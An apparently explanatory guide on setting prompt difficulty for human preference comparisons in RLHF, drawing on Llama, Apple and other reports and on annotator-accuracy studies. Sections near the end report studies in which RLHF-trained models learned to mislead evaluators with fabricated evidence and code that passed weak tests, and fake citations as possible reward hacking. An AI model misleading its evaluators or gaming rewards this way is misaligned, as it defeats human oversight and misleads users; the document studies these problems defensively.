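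A person should read a sample of the rejected prompts to find the broken ones. The clear prompts with no passes or one pass can go to the annotators who repair answers, or wait until the model is stronger. The team should also send a small random share of all prompts to annotators without screening. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the filter is removing prompts whose answers people would have found worth comparing, and the reward model will train on very few answers to the tasks where the policy fails most often.

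## Raising prompt difficulty from one round to the next

Training changes the model's success rate, so a batch of prompts that suited last month's model may not suit this month's. Suppose the model writes a working merge program 10% of the time in the first round, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. If annotators compare two independent answers each time, they see these pairs:

| Round | Success rate | Mixed | Both poor | Both acceptable |
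|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 32% | 4% | 64% |

In the first round, annotators mostly choose between two broken programs. In the second, the share of pairs with one working and one broken program is close to its maximum. By the third, most pairs contain two working programs, so annotators mainly judge readability and style.

The odds of success in this example go from 1:9 to 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six each time. Real prompts won't improve so evenly, but applying the same factor to other prompts shows what happens to a collection that never changes. A prompt that starts at 80% reaches 96% in the second round and 99% in the third, and its share of mixed pairs falls from 32% to 8% to 1%. A prompt that starts at 2% reaches 11% and then 42%, and its share of mixed pairs rises from 4% to 19% to 49%. A team that deleted this second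 prompt as hopeless in the first round would lose what would have been one of the best prompts in the collection by the third.

New prompts don't solve the problem if they are no harder than the old ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe in which a reward model supplies the labels, splits 60,000 prompts from one pool into three sets of 20,000 and uses one set per round. Unchanged difficulty is less of a problem for this recipe than for a project with human annotators, because it samples 16 answers to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst. At a success rate of 96%, at least one of 16 answers is poor 48% of the time, compared with 8% for two answers.

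### Llama 2's fourteen weekly batches

Meta raised difficulty on purpose for Llama 2. It asked annotators to write fairly simple prompts for the first model, then to move towards more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, four of which appear here:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per answer |
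|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 25 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 47 | 163 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 31 | 215 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 32 | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones got faster. The first four batches contain 6% of all the comparisons and the last four contain 55%, so Meta spent most of the money on later models and harder prompts. Starting with small batches also means that early mistakes in the instructions affect fewer comparisons.

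Touvron and colleagues write that they collected more multi-turn conversations to make the data more complex, and that this made the examples longer. Their figures only partly fit this account. Answers became 63% longer, but the average number of turns, which had recovered from a low of 3.6, was no higher in the last batch than in the first. Prompts stayed short throughout, so their length is almost no evidence that they were getting harder.

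Reward scores are better evidence. Meta sampled answers to the prompts in each batch and scored them with a reward model, and both the median and the maximum score fell from batch to batch. Touvron and colleagues take this as a sign that the later prompts were harder on average. The drop could also come from a change in the kinds of request, because preference labels don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. But Meta had three annotators rate a set of test answers from 1 to 7, and higher ratings generally went with higher scores. That makes comparing averages over many prompts more believable, though it still doesn't give a success rate.

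### What a growing share of near-ties means

Over the same weeks, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues think this happened because the model improved, leaving annotators to choose between "two equally high-quality responses".

The labels alone can't confirm that. Suppose prompts start with a success rate of 0.5, and annotators mark a pair as a near-tie whenever it isn't mixed. The share of near-ties then rises from 50% to 68% in either of these cases:

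| What happens | New success rate | Near-ties | Of which both acceptable | Of which both poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves faster than the prompts get harder | 0.8 | 68% | 64% | 4% |
| The prompts get harder faster than the model improves | 0.2 | 68% | 4% | 64% |

Meta's falling reward scores suggest the second case, or at least count against the first. If the answers to later prompts scored lower, very good answers are an odd explanation for the near-ties. The model did improve on a fixed validation set, where GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. But the annotators were writing their own prompts, which were getting harder.

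A third possibility is that the answers became more alike. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warns that RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which limits the data it can supply for the next round. Touvron and colleagues at Meta varied the sampling temperature to keep answers diverse, and found that the best temperature shifted during RLHF. It was 1.2 to 1.3 for choosing the best of 10 to 100 answers from the RLHF model, and they advise adjusting it as training goes on. A team that leaves the temperature alone may get more near-ties even if the prompts don't change.

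Meta was also adding new annotators throughout, and they had longer answers to read, so some of them may have marked "unsure" because they couldn't tell which answer was better.

I suspect Meta's explanation is right for many of these pairs, but its published figures don't establish it. The cause matters because the remedies conflict. The remedy is harder prompts when both answers are good, but easier prompts or repairs when both are poor, since harder prompts would only produce more poor pairs. When the answers are similar, the remedy is more varied sampling, and when annotators are unsure, it is more time or training. Meta's safety annotators recorded whether each answer was safe, so a weekly count of those labels could have separated the first two causes for safety data. Asking annotators whether the better answer is acceptable would do the same for helpfulness data.

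Waiting to find out is wasteful because weak preferences are less reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The researchers then tested models only on pairs marked "much better" because the "slightly better" labels were too inconsistent.

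A project shouldn't try to eliminate all pairs of good answers, though. Anthropic collected new comparisons using its best current policy, and these included many more high-scoring answers than its earlier data. In its 2022 paper, Anthropic argued that this should help a reward model learn finer distinctions among good answers, which a policy needs once it rarely makes gross mistakes.

### Llama 3's six rounds

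For Llama 3, Meta repeated the cycle six times. After each round, it gave annotators several new models, trained on different data and with different strengths. It reviewed the annotators' comparisons, used the results to improve the prompts and gave them specific feedback. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in the areas where the model lagged. In mathematics, for example, Meta listed skills, found the ones the model did badly on and asked people for prompts that would teach the model those skills.

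Tool use is the clearest example. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators wouldn't have to correct the most basic mistakes. Annotators then worked on single-turn requests, followed by tool use in longer conversations, and finally tasks that involved several steps and data analysis.

This order makes sense because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a one-step task 60% of the time but a four-step task only 13% of the time. Once it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the four-step task 66% of the time.

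| Chance of getting one step right | Mixed pairs, one step | Mixed pairs, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 23% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% |

The one-step task suits the weaker model better, and the four-step task the stronger one. Meta's annotators compared individual messages, so each comparison was only as hard as the next step, and even a long task could produce useful pairs.

Meta also scored some of its training examples for difficulty in two ways. It used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to tag the separate intentions in each prompt, and counted prompts with more intentions as more complex. It also used Llama 3 to grade the difficulty of whole dialogues on a three-point scale. Meta then grouped similar dialogues and ranked those in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Working down each ranking, it kept only examples that weren't too similar to those already kept.

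The number of intentions is at best a rough guide to difficulty. A request for a week of dinners that are vegan, cheap and nut-free, presented in a table, has many intentions, and most current models can handle it. The request for a merge program has one or two. These scores are more useful for keeping a large collection varied than for finding prompts at the edge of what the model can do.

The same caution applies to length as a sign of difficulty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that prompts and answers were longer than for Llama 2, and suggests that the tasks were therefore more complex. Prompts averaged 44.5 tokens, up from 31.4. But general English prompts, 82% of the comparisons, averaged only 36.4 tokens, and coding prompts, at 114, account for much of the rest of the increase. Prompts for reasoning and tool use, surely among the hardest, averaged 47 tokens, and their answers were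 the shortest of any category.

Meta trained its reward model on comparisons from all rounds but used mainly the newest batches for DPO. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the main options for the reward model: train it on only the newest comparisons, train it on all of them, or combine reward models from several rounds. When prompts get harder each round, using only the newest comparisons removes most of the easy requests from the data. Keeping the older comparisons avoids this for the reward model, but a policy trained with DPO on recent batches still needs some ordinary prompts in each new batch.

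### How laboratories chose prompts in 2025

Meta used Llama models to select harder training data for Llama 4 Maverick, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The team had the models judge the difficulty of the data, removed the more than half they tagged as easy, and used the rest for a light round of SFT. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using the updated model to filter the prompts, keeping only those of medium or high difficulty. Meta says this improved the trade-off between compute and accuracy. The team finished with a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with answer quality.

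For its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta measured pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct) and arranged the prompts from easiest to hardest. It also dropped prompts during training whose answers gave the model nothing to learn from, and mixed several kinds of task in each batch.

A team that buys human comparisons shouldn't copy the difficulty of these prompts. Reinforcement learning can sample many answers per prompt, so it can use harder prompts than are suitable for an annotator who sees only two answers. At a success rate of 10%, 16 answers include both a success and a failure 81% of the time, but two answers do so only 18% of the time. Filtering prompts again after each update carries over to human comparisons much better, because a prompt's difficulty depends on the current model in both cases.

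Apple instead selected prompts that graders were likely to label consistently. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a random sample of preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Graders also tended to disagree about which answer was better when they found the answers' helpfulness hard to judge. Apple trained a separate reward model to predict how consistent the labels for a prompt would be, then picked the prompt with the highest predicted consistency from each neighborhood of similar ones.

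The resulting prompts improved scores on several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard by 4% and AlpacaEval by 7%, and raised people's overall satisfaction by 1.3–2.0%. Apple compared them with its previous set of text prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. Apple also used these prompts for reinforcement learning, not for collecting new human labels. Still, the result is a reason for caution about making prompts ever harder, because a prompt on which annotators can't agree may be hard for them without being a good test of the model. Choosing within neighborhoods also keeps some prompts from every area, which a single cutoff for the whole collection would not.

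*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model, describes preference prompts balanced across all the abilities the team wanted to train. Before annotators saw the answers, the team filtered out those that were too similar and had its latest reward models rank the rest, to save time and make the labels more consistent. Ranking in advance is risky on hard prompts, where the reward model has been trained on few good answers. Annotators who start from its ranking may accept its mistakes, and the next reward model would then learn them. A team can test for this by hiding the rankings for a random share of pairs and checking whether the labels differ.

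These accounts are unusually informative. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and handle such data, found that OpenAI described its prompts for the 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues but gave no further information about how it selected prompts for GPT-4 and later work. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the leading laboratories still raise prompt difficulty in weekly batches of human comparisons.

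### What a vendor contract lets a team change

Most teams buy comparisons from a company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw away more of the early data than of the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

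Weekly delivery lets the buyer correct the instructions, the mix of topics and the difficulty of the prompts, but with a delay. If checking a batch takes a week, while annotators work on the next one, corrections based on the first batch can't take effect until the third. In a six-week contract, corrections based on the last two batches come too late.

Early checks are still worth the effort. At $5 a label, $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons, or about 17,000 a week. If a change to the prompts cuts the share of both-poor pairs from 60% to 30% for the last four weeks, the team avoids about 20,000 such pairs, which would have cost $100,000 to label.

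Staffing and delivery dates are harder to change. Vendors book annotators for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a team can't get 50 programmers at a few days' notice. It may also be unable to postpone a delivery until the next model is ready. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline can reach the last weeks still collecting comparisons from a model it doesn't trust, and that data it can't use promptly often goes stale.

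The model doesn't have to change as often as the prompts. Meta produced five RLHF versions of Llama 2 over its 14 batches, so many batches probably brought new prompts without a new version. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a theoretical study of this kind of training, describes a faster cycle at Anthropic, which gave crowdworkers newly trained models roughly every week.

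### A weekly audit

To know which way to move the difficulty, someone has to read the pairs. A reviewer should draw a random sample from each topic before any filtering, hide the annotators' choices and judge whether each answer is acceptable. If a pair takes five minutes, 300 pairs take 25 hours. The results for a coding assistant might look like this invented example, with 100 pairs per topic:

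| Topic | Mixed | Both acceptable | Both poor | Change for the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 20% | 76% | 4% | Ask for harder requests |
| Short programs | 45% | 20% | 35% | None |
| Multi-step data analysis | 12% | 2% | 86% | Ask for single steps, and repair some answers |

The 95% margin of error on the mixed pairs is 6 to 10 percentage points per topic, which is good enough for these decisions. The overall average would not be good enough, because 42% of all 300 pairs have two poor answers, and that figure alone might lead a team to make every prompt easier, including the everyday writing prompts that are already too easy.

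Annotators' notes can make the audit faster. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a project on long research reports, annotators had to give the main reason for each choice and could mark their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers used the reasons only for auditing and sent low-confidence pairs back for another judgment. If many of the reasons for a topic are like "both wrong, but this one is shorter", its prompts are probably too hard.

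Instructions for the next batch should specify a skill and how the task should get harder, because "Write harder prompts" leaves annotators to guess what counts as hard. For example, annotators could first ask for a program that merges edits to different paragraphs, then one that handles edits to the same paragraph, and then one that handles two changes to the same sentence. Each version gives the model a chance to succeed at something slightly beyond what it could do before.

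A team should set aside clear prompts that are still too hard and try them again with each new model. This takes only a few samples per prompt, and the team doesn't have to predict when a model will be able to answer the prompts. Suppose the team samples eight answers to each prompt and sends the prompt back to annotators once at least two pass. The prompt that starts with a success rate of 2% has a 1% chance of returning in the first round, 21% in the second and 92% in the third.

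The model and the prompts both change every week, so the team also needs a fixed basis for comparison. It can keep a few hundred ordinary prompts out of training and have the same reviewers judge the newest model's answers to them. If acceptable answers become more common on these prompts while both-poor pairs become more common in the new batches, the prompts are getting harder faster than the model is improving. Meta also sampled from both the new model and the previous one in the next annotation round, so it could use the ordinary comparisons to check whether the new model was better.

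The team also has to keep its method of sorting prompts into topics fixed. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the share of prompts classified as instruction following dropped, largely because a new model did the classifying. One can estimate from LMArena's accuracy figures that, on identical prompts, the new classifier would apply the instruction-following label about half as often as the old one, and the "hard" label about a fifth more often. A team that changes its classifier should run the new one on old batches before concluding that the prompts have changed.

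### How raising difficulty goes wrong

Annotators who have to write harder prompts may just write longer ones. Adding three paragraphs of background to an easy question gives them more to read but makes the task little harder for the model. A quick test is to sample the model's answers to a short and a long version of the same request. If the success rate is the same, the extra text did not make the prompt harder.

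An annotator under pressure to make the model fail can write a trick prompt, such as a riddle, a request with contradictory conditions or a question that leaves out a fact the answer needs. Trick prompts lower the success rate, and the pairs of poor answers they produce make the task look hard. A team that measures difficulty only by failures will reward the people who write them. Before accepting a prompt, a reviewer can ask who would plausibly send it and what a good answer would contain. If the annotator can't say, the prompt doesn't belong in the batch. A few prompts with missing information are still worth keeping, but the instructions should label them as such.

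The model can also lose skills that nobody is checking. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. Meta had been training each version only on answers sampled from the previous one. Touvron and colleagues found that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, though they give no figures. The loss came from the source of the answers rather than the difficulty of the prompts, but a curriculum that drops simple requests also removes old examples.

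Ordinary requests therefore need a guaranteed share of every batch, even if most of their pairs contain two good answers. Only 37% of the prompts in LMArena's recent data counted as hard, and people who visit a site to compare models probably ask harder questions than most users do. Wang and colleagues describe how Nvidia sampled its general and scientific prompts across levels of complexity as well as topics.

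Benchmarks can hide this kind of loss if the team uses them to choose its data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used one set of evaluations to find weak skills and adjust the training data, and kept a second set unseen during development. A team running weekly audits can do the same with some of its ordinary prompts. If it adjusts the batches until one set looks good, the other can show whether the model has improved more generally.

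## When prompts are too hard for the annotators to judge

A prompt can be the right difficulty for the model and still be too hard for the annotator to judge. Suppose the model now writes a correct merge program half the time, and its incorrect programs lose text only when one person deletes a paragraph that the other has just edited. An annotator tries three simple edits on each program, sees both programs handle them correctly, and picks the one with clearer comments. The prompt has the ideal difficulty judging by the model's success rate, but the label is almost unrelated to which program works.

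### The cost of annotators' mistakes

If annotators pick the correct answer in 90% of mixed pairs on ordinary prompts, 100 mixed pairs produce 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, a surplus of 80. If they manage only 60% on expert prompts, the surplus is 20. With success rate $p$ and annotator accuracy $a$, the expected surplus for each pair they read, mixed or not, is

$$2p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

| Success rate | Annotator accuracy | Mixed pairs per 100 | Surplus of correct labels |
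|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 18 | 14.4 |

A prompt that the model nearly always fails can be more useful than one at the ideal success rate if annotators can judge the answers to the first but mostly guess on the second. When annotators are right less than 50% of the time, their labels favor wrong answers.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of about 40 annotators who are each right 60% of the time is as accurate as one annotator who is right 90% of the time. But people who can't check the substance of an answer tend to rely on the same cues, such as polish. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and one of the two is more polished. In 50 pairs the polished answer is correct, and annotators pick it 90% of the time. In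 the other 50 it is wrong, and they still pick it 70% of the time. The correct answer wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, but the polished one wins 80, so a reward model trained on them is more likely to learn to reward polish than correctness.

Asking annotators whether the better answer is acceptable doesn't help when the prompt is too hard for them to judge. An annotator who misses the errors in two wrong answers will mark the more convincing one acceptable, and nobody will know that the pair needed repair.

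Ordinary annotators may not know enough to judge hard prompts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had more than 420 online participants answer questions from nine test sets. Individuals were right 80% of the time on short factual questions, 38% on graduate-level science questions and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Majority votes raised the last two figures only to 44% and 12.5%. Answering a question is usually harder than choosing between two written answers, so these figures probably understate how well the same people would do as annotators.

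### Models that learn to mislead their evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained on judgments of this kind. One task was to answer two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, and the other was to write programs for difficult coding problems. For the questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from general Chatbot Arena votes.

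For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how their human evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. The 35 evaluators for the reading questions had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people judged correct.

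| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. By the end, evaluators did worse than chance on the first task. If they judged two wrong programs independently, they would recognize both as wrong about 50% of the time before training and 27% afterwards.

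The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540 for the original model's) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. On the reading questions, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

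The time limits affect how far these results apply. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so nobody could read it all in three minutes. Evaluators also judged one answer at a time, and comparing two might have helped them catch some of the errors they missed.

### A re-examination of the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment and found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened stories. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

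This left the model almost no room to improve. Answering every answerable question correctly and guessing on the rest would have raised its accuracy from roughly 52% to about 57%. In the replication, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the reverse of the original result. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions (they also give 35%) and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't test a corrected version.

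A further run complicates the explanation. When the researchers put the cut stories back but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They count this as no reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. That test is narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance may still be learning to persuade. The run had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether this happened.

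The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when the model can learn the task. A model that can't become more accurate may be able to increase its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

The usual screen for difficulty can miss this problem. A model that guesses on two-option questions is right 50% of the time, so half of its pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the prompts look ideal. Before training on such prompts, a team should check that the model does better than guessing and that a capable person could answer from exactly the text the model receives. The annotator and the reward model need that text too.

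### Specialists, time and search tools

The obvious remedy is to have specialists judge these prompts, because errors in specialist subjects often look fine to everyone else. In *LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, wrong answers to real cases cited plausible rules in fluent prose but applied a rule too broadly, missed a condition or added facts that weren't in the prompt. An annotator without legal training is unlikely to notice a missing condition.

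Specialists cost more per label than ordinary annotators but can cost less for the same accuracy. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, paid subject experts $250 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute comparison costs about $83, against $5 for an ordinary label. In the earlier example, it took about 40 ordinary labels to match one annotator who was 90% accurate, and those would cost $200.

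Some evidence suggests that specialists pay less attention to appearances. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analysed such votes and found that length had no significant effect and that answers with more citations did slightly worse. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where members of the public voted, longer answers and those with more citations tended to win. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, since *SciArena* also removed formatting and gave both models the same papers.

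More time and a search engine help people less than one might expect once they have seen an answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Giving them a list of AI-written research questions didn't improve accuracy.

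Ten others did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but it may be worth having annotators research a prompt and write down what a correct answer needs before they read either response.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong, though not overall. Two answers that disagree may help an annotator in the same way, by showing where to look, but two answers with the same mistake don't.

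Paying annotators for accuracy does not reliably improve it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Requiring people to correct any label they marked as wrong made them miss more errors. Projects that ask annotators to repair bad answers risk the same problem. If marking an answer unacceptable means another half hour of work, some annotators will mark it acceptable, so it is safer to give the repair to someone else or pay for it separately.

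### Reference answers and tests

Given a reference answer, annotators can compare responses against it instead of relying on their own expertise. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators saw the correct answer next to the two responses and could choose "Both bad / cannot judge". That option should be split in two, because a team needs to repair the answers if both are wrong, but find another annotator if the first can't tell.

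References also help AI judges. In *LegalScope*, AI scores closely matched human review on exam questions with reference answers, but for individual answers to real cases, their correlation with two lawyers' scores was only 0.31. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working with AI models and search tools matched a trusted set of human labels better than people working alone, especially on objective questions.

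For code, someone who knows where such programs usually fail should write the tests before annotators see the answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, letting evaluators run the code was not enough. Even when the tests are correct, annotators can disagree, because people also judge code by its readability and design. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena, a site where people can run the programs they compare, were nearly tied in votes, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, though the models on BigCodeArena may have been closer in ability.

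If a team has a reference answer or good tests, it may not need a person to judge correctness. Annotators can then compare the answers that pass.

### Critiques written by a model

If nobody has a reference answer, a model can flag possible errors for the annotator to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described them, then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did on their own, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each program.

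CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than the contractors who worked alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When someone rerated answers labeled flawless without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, and some people may have believed a problem it invented. The researchers didn't test whether labels made with critiques produce a better model.

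How much an AI assistant helps raters depends on how much of its opinion they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check sentences written by Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, while raters who saw only its search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall.

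Quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice, and showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. Over the same period, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. A project that introduces an assistant should therefore keep some annotators working without it and test the assistant again as annotators improve.

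Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5 mini was unsure. Showing people its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, the improvement was small and not significant.

When a preference pair is hard to judge, the safest way to help annotators is probably to give them a specific claim they can test, such as "this program loses text if one person deletes the paragraph", with an example to run. A critique that ends by naming the better answer mostly encourages annotators to agree with it.

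### Signs that annotators are out of their depth

Falling agreement on hard prompts is an early sign. If two annotators are each right with probability $a$ and make independent mistakes, they agree on a mixed pair with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

That is 82% for annotators who are right 90% of the time and 52% for those who are right 60% of the time.

Low agreement is a stronger sign that annotators are inaccurate than high agreement is that they are accurate. In the earlier example with polished answers, annotators agree 70% of the time because they share a liking for polish, but they are right only 60% of the time. Using the formula would give an estimated accuracy of 82%.

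Showing annotators the same AI critique can also make them agree more without improving their labels. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but closer agreement after a team introduces critiques doesn't prove that the labels are better.

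Pairs with a known correct answer are a much better check. A team can take a working program, have an engineer insert a subtle bug, as OpenAI's contractors did, and mix the two versions into the annotators' ordinary work. With 100 such pairs, the margin of error on accuracy is at most 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 90%. Inserted bugs differ from a model's own mistakes, so some pairs should use errors that specialists found in real model answers.

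The team should also check whether the longer or more confident answer wins more often on hard prompts than on easy ones. A stronger test is to reverse which answer is longer, as *JudgmentBench* did, and see whether the preference changes.

Citations need a similar check. In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, but they suggest that many users didn't open the links.

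A model trained on such votes could be rewarded for inventing sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had gone through SFT or later training, but not in base models overall. A simple preference model that used only the surface features of citations favored the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite.

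Annotators' notes can also show that prompts are too hard for them to judge. If their reasons on hard prompts are mostly about clarity and detail, while specialists reading the same pairs find factual errors, the annotators are judging the qualities they can see rather than accuracy. A low share of "both bad" votes on prompts that the model usually fails is another warning sign.

If accuracy on the known pairs falls to around 60% in one subject, the team should stop making that subject's prompts harder for those annotators, even if the model succeeds often enough to justify harder ones. It can send the existing prompts to specialists, or hold them back until someone has written a reference answer or a test.
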